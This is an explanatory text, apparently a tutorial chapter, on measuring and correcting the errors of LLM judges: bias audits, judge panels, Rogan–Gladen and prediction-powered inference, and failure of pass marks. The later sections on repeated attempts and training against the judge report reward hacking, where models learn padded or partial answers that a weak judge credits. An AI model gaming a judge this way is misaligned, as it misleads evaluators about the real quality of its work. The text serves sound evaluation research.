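An evaluator can quickly check whether the judge leans towards one answer by asking the reversed question. Suppose the invented judge answers "yes" to "Is this story easy to follow?" for 140 of the 200 stories. If its answers were consistent, it would answer "yes" to "Is this story hard to follow?" for the other 60. If it does so for only 36, at least 24 stories got "no" both times. Some of these may be neither easy nor hard, so the evaluator should read them before concluding that the judge leans towards "no". Many stories with "yes" both times would suggest that it leans towards "yes".

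This check can't detect leniency, because a judge that missed the confusing scene would give consistent but wrong answers.

Only human labels reveal that error. In *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*, Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) measured its direction by averaging the judge's score minus the human score. Four of the five judges were too generous, by 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points, and the fifth, GPT-5.4, was too strict by 1.1 points. By the same measure, the invented judge is too generous by 10 points.

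### Whether more judges help

A vote among several judges corrects an error only when enough of them avoid it. Suppose three judges each pass 90% of clear stories (sensitivity) and fail 60% of unclear ones (specificity). If their errors are independent, a majority vote catches 65% of the unclear stories. Failing a story on a single "no" catches 94% but passes only 73% of the clear ones. If all three judges make the same mistakes, both rules catch 60% of the unclear stories, the same as a single judge.

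Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much real judges' errors overlap. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The number of independent votes that a panel is worth is

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

where k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, this gives 9 / 4.13 = 2.2. Even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 votes.

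On the first dataset, the panel was right on 72.0% of the items, compared with 71.8% for its best member and about 67.5% for the average judge. On two other datasets, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points. But an evaluator needs labels to know which judge is best, so a panel can still be a sensible choice for someone who has none.

In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether a different kind of judge makes different errors. They compared two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three general-purpose models on nine sets of human judgements, which they call panels. Two panels had yes-no criteria. The other seven covered texts such as essays and chatbot replies, and mostly used ordered scales such as 1 to 5.

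On all seven ordinal panels, the judges agreed with one another more than with the human labels. On essays by language learners, for example, weighted kappa, which penalizes larger disagreements more, averaged 0.38 between judges and 0.18 between judges and labels. These figures come from Jev and the three model judges, and results with the Decider were similar.

The overlap was greatest where Jev was most confident. Rao and Callison-Burch took Jev's 12 most confident errors from each ordinal panel, 84 in all, and checked the three model judges' verdicts on the same items. Of those 252 verdicts, 96.0% repeated Jev's wrong answer. The expected share was 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's most confident errors, the observed and expected shares were 86.5% and 47.9%.

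Some of these errors may be matters of opinion. Of the 72 confident errors on panels with several raters, 62 were on items the raters disagreed on. The raters may also have followed conventions missing from the judges' prompts, since the raters had each benchmark's original instructions and the judges had rewritten criteria. On the essays, 36% of the human labels were at the top two levels, but Jev and the three model judges put at most 4% there. They may have reserved those levels for nearly perfect essays, while the raters had learners in mind. Rao and Callison-Burch call this explanation exploratory, and it doesn't fit the Decider, which came much closer to the human levels on essays. An evaluator can test it by adding the raters' full instructions and a few rated examples to the prompt.

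Good calibration doesn't prevent such shared errors. On the two yes-no panels, Jev's calibration error was 0.056 and 0.096, compared with 0.13 for the invented judge. But on one of those panels, the model judges again repeated Jev's most confident errors more often than expected. No jury that combined the judges' verdicts was clearly more accurate than its best member.

Similar judgements of individual qualities may explain part of the overlap. *JudgeProfile* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that when two models disagreed about which of two answers was better overall, they still agreed 85.9% of the time about which had more of a particular quality, such as clarity. Seven people also agreed about individual qualities far more than about the overall winner, so this agreement isn't necessarily a fault. But it suggests that using a second model to judge clarity may add little new information.

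A panel is more useful against errors specific to one judge. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a vote of five models from different families cut GPT-5's self-preference ratio on code from 20 to 4. When the judges are all too lenient, the voting rule matters more. In the Singapore study, a majority vote of the 14 checkers caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting feedback when at least four checkers objected raised this to 30.9%, while still accepting 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed human labels to choose that threshold, which still let most of the invalid feedback through.

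### A short audit

The evaluator can check for the main biases with about 50 stories that score near the pass mark, including plenty that humans call unclear. Each story gets a second version that differs in one respect:

| What changes | How to make the second version | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Add sentences that repeat what the reader already knows | Padded stories pass more often |
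| Style | Polish the sentences but keep the events and any confusion | Unclear stories begin to pass |
| Author | Keep the text and change only the name of the author | The score changes with the name |

Someone who doesn't know the judge's scores should confirm that each padded or polished version is as easy to follow as the original. The judge then reads every version separately, with the same prompt. It should also read the originals a second time, because some verdicts change by chance. When Sun and colleagues ran the same judge twice on the same records at a temperature of 0.7, 6% to 9% of the verdicts changed.

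The direction of the changes is the most useful result. Suppose that padding turns 12 invented stories from fail to pass and 3 from pass to fail. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 4% of the time, so the judge probably favours longer stories.

Changing the name tests only the effect of the label. To check whether the judge favours its own model's writing, the evaluator removes all names and compares the judge's scores with those of outside judges, as described above.

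If the audit finds a bias, the evaluator can reword the question, adjust the scores using human labels or try another judge. Telling the judge to ignore length or style is the easiest fix, but it failed on the essays that Jadhav and colleagues tested, so the evaluator should repeat the audit after adding that instruction.

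## Estimating the true pass rate from the judge's verdicts

Suppose the invented agent writes 2,000 more stories of the same kind, and no human rates them. The judge passes 1,400 of them, or 70%. The judge also passed 70% of the labelled sample of 200 stories, but the raters called only 60% of that sample clear, so 70% is probably higher than the true pass rate for the new stories too.

A judge's pass rate combines the good texts it passes correctly with the bad texts it passes by mistake:

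judge's pass rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

For the invented judge, this is (0.60 × 0.90) + (0.40 × 0.40) = 0.70. The gap between the two rates isn't always ten points. With the same sensitivity and specificity, it depends on how many of the stories are clear:

| Invented judge | | | | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True pass rate | 20% | 60% | 80% | 95% |
| Judge's pass rate | 50% | 70% | 80% | 87.5% |

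The judge's errors are mostly false passes when few stories are clear and mostly false fails when nearly all are. The two kinds of error cancel out only at a true pass rate of 80%. The judge's pass rate changes only half as much as the true rate, so an agent that improves by 40 points appears to improve by 20.

Judging more texts doesn't remove this bias, because the judge makes the same kinds of error on the extra texts. With 2,000 stories, the usual 95% confidence interval around the judge's pass rate is 68% to 72%. With 20,000, it narrows to 69.4% to 70.6%, which makes the wrong figure look more certain. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) simulated a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.70. Intervals of this kind almost never contained the true pass rate, except at the few true rates where the judge's two kinds of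 error nearly cancelled out.

### Correcting for the judge's error rates

Lee and colleagues recommend a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It solves the equation above for the true rate. Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives

judge's pass rate = true rate × (sensitivity + specificity − 1) + (1 − specificity)

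and rearranging gives the Rogan–Gladen formula:

true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For the 2,000 new stories, the result is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50 = 0.60.

Dividing by 0.50 also doubles the random error in the judge's pass rate. With 2,000 stories, a standard error of about 1 percentage point becomes about 2. For a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the divisor is 0.10, which multiplies the error by ten. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, the formula divides by zero. Such a judge passes the same share of good and bad texts, so its pass rate contains no information about the true rate.

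The judge's error rates are uncertain too, since the specificity of 0.60 comes from only 80 unclear stories. Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in their confidence interval. Leaving aside small-sample adjustments, the standard error of the corrected rate is

√(A + B + C) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

where

- A = judge's pass rate × (1 − judge's pass rate) / number of texts judged
- B = (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of bad texts labelled
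- C = (true rate)² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of good texts labelled

In the invented example, A is 0.000105, B is 0.00048 and C is 0.00027, so B and C, which come from the labelled sample, make up nearly 90% of the total. With the adjustments, the 95% interval runs from 48% to 72%. Having the judge read a million more stories would reduce A to almost zero but narrow the interval by less than two percentage points.

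Lee and colleagues tested the interval on human votes comparing chatbots, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. For each of six chatbots, the interval contained the true share of wins in 95 to 99 of 100 random splits of the data. The average intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

They also advise labelling more of whichever group, good or bad texts, adds more uncertainty. The evaluator starts with about ten of each, estimates the error rates, and then aims for

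bad texts / good texts = (1 / judge's pass rate − 1) × √((1 − specificity) / (1 − sensitivity))

For the invented judge, this gives a ratio of 0.43 × 2 = 0.86, or about 92 unclear and 108 clear stories out of 200. The existing sample has 80 and 120, so changing the split would hardly matter here, though it matters more when one group is rare.

However, the evaluator doesn't know which stories are unclear until people have read them. Searching only the stories the judge failed would be quicker, but it would miss the unclear stories the judge passed and make the judge's specificity look far too high.

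### Prediction-powered inference

Another method measures the judge's average error on the labelled sample and adds it to the judge's pass rate with the sign reversed. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for research that supplements a small dataset with machine-learning predictions, in fields such as astronomy and ecology. For a yes-no judge, the estimate is

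true rate = judge's pass rate on unlabelled texts + average of (human label − judge's verdict) on labelled texts

where yes counts as 1 and no as 0. Each false pass in the labelled sample adds −1 to the sum, each false fail adds +1, and correct verdicts add nothing. The invented judge made 32 false passes and 12 false fails on 200 stories, so the average difference is (12 − 32) / 200 = −0.10. The estimate for the new stories is 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

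This method doesn't divide by a number that may be close to zero and makes no assumption about why the judge errs, but it requires the labelled texts to be a random sample of the texts in question. It also works with yes-scores. In the invented sample, the average yes-score is about 0.65 and the share of clear stories is 0.60, so the correction is about −0.05.

If the judge is poor, the human labels alone can give a narrower interval, as *PPI++* (2023) points out. The solution in that paper is to weight the judge's contribution by its usefulness:

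true rate = human pass rate on labelled texts + weight × (judge's pass rate on unlabelled texts − judge's pass rate on labelled texts)

A weight of 1 gives the original method, and a weight of 0 leaves out the judge's verdicts. The best weight for the invented judge is about 0.52. If that judge had passed 74% of the new stories, the weighted estimate would be 62%, while the original method would give 64%.

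Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared these methods when the labelled texts are a random sample. They proved that, with large samples, prediction-powered inference is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction for any imperfect judge that does better than chance. One reason is that the Rogan–Gladen formula uses the human labels only to estimate the judge's error rates, and ignores the direct evidence that 60% of the labelled stories were clear. For yes-no verdicts, the weighted version of prediction-powered inference reaches the best precision possible.

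| Invented example: 200 labelled and 2,000 unlabelled stories | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's pass rate, uncorrected | 70% | 68% to 72% |
| Rogan–Gladen correction | 60% | 48% to 72% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 60% | 53% to 67% |
| Weighted version | 60% | 54% to 66% |
| The 200 human labels alone | 60% | 53% to 67% |

Here the Rogan–Gladen interval is much wider than the interval from the human labels alone. Even the weighted method improves on that interval only slightly.

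Real judges can be just as unhelpful. Chen and colleagues estimated how often people preferred Claude Opus 4 to each of three rivals. They combined verdicts from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2 with human votes on 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons. The 90% intervals averaged 27 to 30 percentage points wide with the weighted method, 35 to 44 with the unweighted one and 76 to 96 with the Rogan–Gladen correction. By a simple calculation, the 41 to 49 human votes alone would have given intervals of roughly 23 to 26 points, so these judges probably added nothing useful.

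In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026) asked when the Rogan–Gladen correction needs fewer human labels than rating a random sample directly. Eight models judged one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, giving 56 pairs of judge and answering model. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge and the best division of human labels, the correction saved labels for only 6 pairs on text questions and for none on questions with images.

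A judge's accuracy was a poor predictor of these savings. Claude Sonnet 5 judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers correctly, but the correction would have needed four times as many labels as direct rating. GPT-5.5 had answered about 81% of the questions correctly, so a judge that passed every answer would have been about 81% accurate. Choi and colleagues didn't test the weighted method, which gives a poor judge less influence.

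### Reusing an old labelled sample

The Rogan–Gladen correction still works when the new texts are better or worse than the labelled ones, provided the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Suppose a revised version of the invented agent writes clear stories 80% of the time, so the judge passes 80%. With the old labelled sample, the Rogan–Gladen formula gives the correct 80%. Prediction-powered inference gives 70% and the weighted version 65%, because both assume that the old sample is typical of the new stories. In simulations by Lee and colleagues, the Rogan–Gladen estimate was the only one of five that stayed unbiased when the true pass rate differed between the labelled and new texts.

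Error rates measured by labeling one agent's texts may not apply to another agent, because the judge may err differently on its writing. For the third invented agent, whose polished style leads the judge to pass more unclear stories, the judge's pass rate is 82% and its specificity is only 0.30. Correcting this pass rate with the original agent's error rates gives (0.82 + 0.60 − 1) / 0.50 = 0.84. Both agents have a true pass rate of 60%, but the correction doubles the apparent difference between them from 12 points to 24.

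Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a reversal of this kind with real models. Two judges, including Mistral Large, marked the reasoning of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B on exam questions with known answers. In biology, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. These are the estimates of its lead with Mistral Large as the judge:

| Method | Estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
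|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, labels from Qwen's answers only | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate labels for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Weighted prediction-powered inference, separate labels | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

Using the shared labels increased the error and put Qwen ahead with confidence, although Gemma was better. The judge's sensitivity and specificity added up to 1.38 on Qwen's answers but only 1.09 on Gemma's, so it could barely distinguish between Gemma's right and wrong answers. Only the last method put Gemma ahead, and its interval did not include the true lead of 4.8 points.

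Checking whether the judge's error rates differ between models can reveal a problem with a shared correction but can't rule one out. In maths, the two models were practically tied and Fiedler found no clear difference in how well the judge assessed them, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. An evaluator comparing agents should therefore label a separate sample from each, and label new texts when an agent changes enough that the judge's error rates might change too.

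### How many texts people need to read

The number of human ratings needed depends on the precision the evaluator wants and on how well the verdicts predict the human labels. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, gives a formula for it, which can be rearranged as

ratings needed = N × (1 − R²) / (N / T − R²)

N is the total number of texts the judge reads, including the labelled ones, and T is the number of human ratings that would be enough without a judge. R² is the squared correlation between human and judge, about 0.29 for the invented judge's verdicts.

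An evaluator without a judge needs about 369 ratings to estimate a true rate near 60% to within 5 points. With the invented judge and 2,200 stories, the number falls to 277. A judge with an R² of 0.7 would reduce it to 126.

The number of ratings needed never falls below T × (1 − R²), however many texts the judge reads. In Kim's main example, T is 200 and R² is 0.7, so the minimum is 60. If the judge reads 2,000 texts, only 65 ratings are needed. Kim warns that a small pilot can overestimate R² and leave the evaluator with too few labels, so it is safer to plan with a low value of R².

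The evaluator can also label more texts of the kinds the judge rates less reliably, then weight the results to match the whole batch. In Kim's examples, this reduced the number of ratings needed by at most about 13%, so a simple random sample is a good start.

Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends at least 30 human labels for each system compared, and never fewer than 15. In Arawjo's simulations, adding a judge with an R² of 0.4 made the human labels as informative as about 1.5 times as many without a judge, while a judge with an R² below 0.2 was hardly worth using. The invented judge falls between these two, making its 200 human labels as informative as about 270 without a judge.

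The correction is still needed when agreement is high. In one of Arawjo's simulations with a biased judge, kappa was 0.81, yet uncorrected tests found a difference between equally good systems about 37% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. Perfect agreement on a small sample is also a problem, because prediction-powered inference then treats the judge as error-free. Arawjo suggests adding two made-up texts for each system, one false pass and one false fail, and disclosing them.

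### Individual verdicts stay the same

All these methods correct only the average, not individual verdicts. The estimate of 60% means that about 1,200 of the 2,000 new stories are clear. If the judge's error rates hold, the 1,400 stories it passed include about 320 unclear ones, and the 600 it failed include about 120 clear ones, but the correction doesn't identify which stories these are. Failing the 200 passed stories with the lowest scores would lower the judge's pass rate to 60%, but some of those stories would be clear, and many unclear ones would still pass. An evaluator who needs better individual verdicts has to improve the judge or have people read the stories.

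### What to report

Arawjo and Fiedler both provide checklists for publishing results from model judges. For a pass rate, a report should state:

- **The judge:** the exact model version and settings, such as the temperature.
- **The prompt:** the full text, including any examples. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), using mostly "yes" examples raised the measured accuracy of the same answers by 26.8 points on one test and 15.6 on another. Using mostly "no" examples caused no comparable drop.
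- **The pass mark:** its value and how the evaluator chose it.
- **The labelled sample:** how many texts it contains, which agent wrote them, how the evaluator selected them, who rated them and how the ratings became labels.
- **The error rates:** sensitivity and specificity with their intervals, separately for each agent in a comparison.
- **The result:** the judge's raw pass rate, the corrected rate, the method of correction and the confidence interval.

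The report should also specify whether the result describes only the texts in the batch or everything the agent might write under the same conditions. NIST, the US standards agency, makes the same distinction between a model's accuracy on a fixed benchmark and its accuracy on similar questions in general. The intervals differ because only the interval for the general result has to account for which texts were chosen.

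For the invented agent, the main result would be an estimated true pass rate of 60% for stories of this kind in general, with a 95% interval of 54% to 66%. The report would also include the judge's raw pass rate, which was 70% on 2,000 unlabelled stories at a pass mark of 0.5. It would name the correction method, weighted prediction-powered inference with 200 human labels, and give the judge's sensitivity of 0.90 and specificity of 0.60 on those labels.

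## When a pass mark stops working

An evaluator chooses a pass mark to suit a particular agent, judge and procedure. If any of these changes, the same mark can let through many more bad stories, and the pass rate may barely change.

### A different agent

Suppose the evaluator keeps the invented judge but switches to a cheaper agent, which writes clear stories only 20% of the time. The judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same:

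| Invented example | Original agent | Cheaper agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stories that humans call clear | 60% | 20% |
| Stories that pass at a mark of 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| Share of those passed stories that are clear | 77% | 36% |
| Share of stories passed at a mark of 0.8 that are clear | 88% | 56% |

The judge catches the same share of unclear stories as before, but the cheaper agent writes twice as many. Nearly two-thirds of the stories that pass at a mark of 0.5 are now unclear. The judge's pass rate is only a weak warning, because it falls half as far as the true pass rate.

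The change also spoils calibration. A calibrated score of 0.80 means the odds that readers find a story clear are 4 to 1. Across all stories, those odds were 60 to 40 (1.5) for the original agent and are 20 to 80 (0.25) for the cheaper one, a sixth as high. If the distribution of scores among clear stories is the same as before, and so is the distribution among unclear ones, the odds behind every score also fall to a sixth. A score of 0.80 now means odds of 0.67, or a 40% chance. An evaluator who had set the mark at 0.75, because a false pass is three times as bad as a false fail, would have to raise it to about 0.95. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) makes the general point that calibration is specific to one collection of texts, and that after a change of task a judge can still rank answers correctly while its probabilities become unusable.

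If the judge's error rates stay the same, the evaluator can estimate the new true pass rate with the correction formula and adjust the pass mark to match. But the error rates may change with the agent. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* tested three judges on code patches that 35 agents had written for the same 250 software problems, and used automatic tests to determine which patches worked. One judge, GPT-6 Sol, passed between 2% and 69% of the faulty patches, depending on the agent. All three judges tended to pass more faulty patches from better agents. On the same problems, false-pass rates were 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the better half of the agents than for the rest. A follow-up with eight agents built on different software found the same pattern.

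The automatic tests are also sometimes wrong. Another model disputed the test result for 23% of the patches that failed the tests but that most judges had passed, though it did so no more often for strong agents than for weak ones. Perhaps a better agent's mistakes look more like correct work. If that is also true of fiction, a more skilful agent's confusing scenes would be harder for the judge to notice.

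A judge's scores can depend as much on an agent's habits as on its ability. In the same study, GPT-6 Sol rated GPT-4o 17.8 points better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet at retail customer service, although GPT-4o had succeeded 9 points less often. Nearly a third of the reasons GPT-6 Sol gave for rejecting Claude's successful conversations cited a rule against using a tool and replying in the same turn. Claude broke that rule in every conversation, but this didn't affect whether a conversation counted as successful.

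Rerunning the judge on the old labelled stories can't reveal any of this, because those stories haven't changed. People have to rate new stories, preferably ones by both agents on the same premises. In the coding study, using the old agent's error rates to correct the new agent's result raised the average error in the comparison from 3.8 to 19.5 points. Checking 80 problems directly gave a 95% interval about 15 points wide, and adding the judge's verdicts narrowed it by only 5%.

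### Scores near the ceiling

A pass mark can't separate good texts from better ones when nearly all scores are at the top of the scale. *Preserving What Matters* (2026) reports this problem in choosing among newer models for writing summaries. On three public test sets, every model's average score for avoiding made-up content was at least 9.972 out of 10. The Llama judge that gave every AI story a 5 on several qualities had the same problem.

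When almost every text passes, either the texts are good or the judge gives high scores to everything. The evaluator can find out which by having the judge score some texts that are known to be worse. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) did something similar after its judges gave tightly bunched scores to reference translations and summaries. When the judges scored the output of real systems instead, every judge's average fell and its scores spread out, so the bunching had come from the texts. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), the bunching came from the judges. Two Qwen models scored most solutions to hard maths problems near 10 on a scale from 1 to 10, while two GPT-OSS models used much more of the scale for the same solutions.

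The evaluator could take 20 stories that scored near 1, remove the cues that show who is speaking, and run the judge again. If the scores drop sharply, the judge can still detect an unclear story, and the pass mark still works as a minimum standard. To measure further improvement, the evaluator needs a harder question, such as whether a reader would follow the story without rereading any of it.

If the scores barely change, the evaluator needs a different question or a different judge. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) suggests that judges are generous because most answers look good when there is no better one to compare them with. When Llama 70B rated answers from 1 to 5, it gave the better answer in a pair a higher rating only 50.1% of the time, partly because of ties. Raising the pass mark to 0.99 is a poor solution because small changes in the question's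 wording could then decide which stories pass.

### A different judge

*Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (Laskar, Singh and colleagues, October 2026) compared five judges on the same conversations, in which models acted as customer-support agents. Each judge rated the conversations from 1 to 5 on five qualities. The pass rule uses only two of these ratings directly, although the paper describes pass or fail as a summary of all five. To pass, a conversation must score at least 4 both for following the required steps and for respecting the company's limits. It must also end appropriately, include no invented action and pass automatic checks on tool use.

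Gemma 4 31B gave higher average ratings than the other four judges on all five qualities. Under the same pass rule, GPT-5.4 passed 58.6% of the time when Gemma was the judge and 33.8% when GPT-5.5 was. For following the required steps, Gemma gave GPT-5.4 an average rating of 4.03, while the other judges' averages were between 3.25 and 3.46. Many conversations were therefore close to the cutoff of 4, where a slightly stricter judge changes the verdict. All five judges still ranked GPT-5.4 first of the 17 models in the main comparison. Without human labels, the study can't show whether Gemma was too generous or the others too strict.

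Moving to a newer model from the same company can also change the results:

| Pass rate of the agent | Judged by GPT-5 | Judged by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 36.6% | 33.8% |
| GPT-5 | 22.6% | 13.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 14.6% | 14.6% |

GPT-5 was well ahead of Qwen3.5-9B with the older judge but slightly behind it with the newer one. Self-preference may explain part of GPT-5's drop, because the older judge was assessing its own model's conversations. Lowering the pass mark for all three agents wouldn't restore the old results, because their pass rates changed by different amounts.

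Old labelled stories are useful here because any change in the verdicts must come from the judge. Some change is normal, though. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, the three judges repeated 88% to 92% of their verdicts when asked about the same patches again later. The evaluator should therefore measure the usual rate of change first and investigate when it rises.

Before a planned replacement, the evaluator runs the new judge on the labelled sample and uses the human labels to choose a new pass mark, as for the original judge. If the evaluator has also kept the texts of old batches, the new judge can score those too, so that past and present pass rates can be compared without mixing two judges. But replacements aren't always planned. During the coding study, Claude Opus 5.5 stopped returning verdicts after 87% of the patches, and the researchers left it out of their main analysis instead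 of substituting another model.

### Repeated attempts

If an agent can submit another story whenever the judge rejects one, it gets several chances to benefit from a mistake. Suppose it keeps submitting unclear stories. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance that at least one story passes is

1 − (1 − false-pass rate)^(number of tries)

| Invented judge | 1 try | 3 tries | 10 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
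| Mark of 0.5 (false-pass rate 0.40) | 40% | 78% | 99% |
| Mark of 0.8 (false-pass rate 0.15) | 15% | 39% | 80% |

Errors are unlikely to be independent when the stories share a premise or are drafts of the same text. In the extreme case, the judge always misses the confusion on 40% of premises and always detects it on the rest, so the chance of passing stays at 40% however often the agent tries. Real judges probably fall between independence and this extreme. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* found a typical correlation of 0.22 between judges' errors on two agents' attempts at the same web task. In a simple model with that correlation between tries, the chance of passing within three tries is about 69% with a pass mark of 0.5 and 32% with a pass mark of 0.8.

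An agent that learns from each rejection could do better than one that makes independent tries. If the judge's feedback is that a scene is confusing, the agent may fix the scene, as intended. It may also find a change that gets a yes from the judge but doesn't help readers.

Retrying doesn't make the accepted stories better. If each try is a fresh story of the same average quality, the first story to pass is as likely to be clear as any other story that passes. For the cheaper invented agent at a mark of 0.5, an accepted story has a 36% chance of being clear, however many tries are allowed. The original agent writes a clear story 60% of the time on its first try, without any judge. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found the same limit with programs that models rewrote until they passed automatic tests. Weaker models could not catch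 up with a strong enough model by retrying, and when false passes were penalized, the best number of tries was often below ten.

A gap between the first-try pass rate and the final pass rate is the warning sign. With three independent tries, the original agent's pass rate rises from 70% on the first try to 97% overall, but still only 77% of the accepted stories are clear. The evaluator should record every attempt, report the first-try rate and limit the number of tries. Raising the pass mark also helps, as does having a person read stories that passed only after a rejection.

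### Choosing the best of several drafts

Instead of retrying, an evaluator may ask for four drafts on the same premise and keep the one with the highest score. A judge can agree fairly well with people overall and still be bad at picking the best draft. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, a study from March 2026, had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. GPT-5's scores correlated at 0.47 with the reference scores across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt.

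Most of the variation in both sets of scores was between prompts. Some prompts tended to get good answers and others poor ones, and the judge's scores reflected this. The same could happen with fiction if the judge scores stories about a trip to the shops higher because they are usually clearer than stories about time travel. This would raise its correlation with human ratings but wouldn't help it choose among four drafts about time travel.

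GPT-5 picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Its choices achieved 21% of the possible improvement over random choice, where 100% means always picking the best answer. Ties were part of the problem, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores and gave two answers to the same prompt equal scores 67% of the time. A newer judge, GPT-5.2, achieved 69% of the possible improvement on a smaller set of prompts, so the weakness varies between judges.

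The study's calibration errors, 0.12 for stated probabilities and 0.27 for token probabilities, are for confidence in a choice between two answers, so they don't apply to yes-scores for single stories. Better calibration wouldn't have improved the selection anyway. In the study, recalibrating five judges' scores without changing their order raised the overall correlation by about 23% on average but didn't improve the judges' choices.

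Comparing drafts directly can help, though not always. When there were two answers per prompt, asking GPT-5 which was better raised the share of the possible improvement it captured from 21% to 61%. But both models tested did worse when they compared every pair among four answers than when they scored each answer separately, although the GPT-5 test used only 40 prompts. An evaluator who wants to use a judge to select drafts should have people rate several drafts of each premise, then count how often the draft the judge ranks highest is also the one people rate highest.

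### Training against the judge

A judge's mistakes matter most when its verdicts are used to train the model it judges. In reinforcement learning, that model writes many texts, the judge scores them, and training makes the model more likely to write the kind that scored well. If the judge consistently passes a certain kind of bad story, the model can learn to write that kind.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained models to answer medical and science questions, using a judge to score each answer against a list of yes-no criteria. They checked the results with a panel of three stronger models. With a weak judge, the training score kept rising while the panel's score levelled off. The judge often gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, implied something without stating it, or was just on the right topic.

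A stronger judge made far fewer of these mistakes, but the criteria still caused problems. On medical questions, evaluators that used the criteria usually preferred the trained model, while those that judged overall quality usually preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded including something, and few criteria penalised errors or padding. An agent trained on the earlier questions about clarity could similarly learn to name the speaker in every line, which would earn a yes but make the story tiresome. Adding up criteria also lets easy ones make up for a critical failure. As an alternative, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes grouping criteria that must all be met.

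Pass-fail verdicts can also hide changes in the scores behind them. Cole (2026), in *Binarization Flattens the Score Space*, treats each verdict as a hidden score compared with a cutoff. Suppose training halves every story's distance from a cutoff of 0.5. In this invented example, the third grade, "partly clear", covers scores from 0.35 to 0.5:

| Score before | Score after | Pass or fail | With three grades |
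|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.40 | Fail both times | Changes from "not clear" to "partly clear" |
| 0.60 | 0.55 | Pass both times | "Clear" both times |
| 0.90 | 0.70 | Pass both times | "Clear" both times |

The best story now scores much lower, but no pass-fail verdict has changed. Cole calls any such proportional movement of scores towards or away from the cutoff a stretch. Even the full pattern of verdicts on every criterion can't reveal a stretch. Adding a third grade to pass and fail creates a second cutoff, and Cole proves that no stretch can then stay hidden if the scores follow normal distributions and both cutoffs stay fixed.

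Cole tested this with a judge that graded maths and science answers on seven criteria. Cole constructed 14 stretches, one for each criterion in each subject, and all of them showed up only when the judge used three grades instead of pass-fail verdicts. Searches through answers from ordinary training found no change that was exactly hidden, so it is unclear how often the problem arises in practice. The statistical model also failed on medical conversations, which are closer to subjective judgement than maths is.

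A third grade can't show movement within a grade. It also can't distinguish a real improvement from another change that raises scores on every criterion, as a confident, flattering style might if it made the judge more generous overall. In one constructed case, two versions of a model received identical grades although their predicted accuracy differed by 18 points. Finer scales wouldn't have shown the difference, so Cole recommends checking such gains against outside evidence.

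An evaluator who saves the yes-scores already has more detail than three grades would provide. If the scores move towards the pass mark while the pass rate stays the same, the evaluator can see a change that the pass rate misses. But Cole did not test continuous scores, and a lower yes-score may mean only that the judge is less certain.

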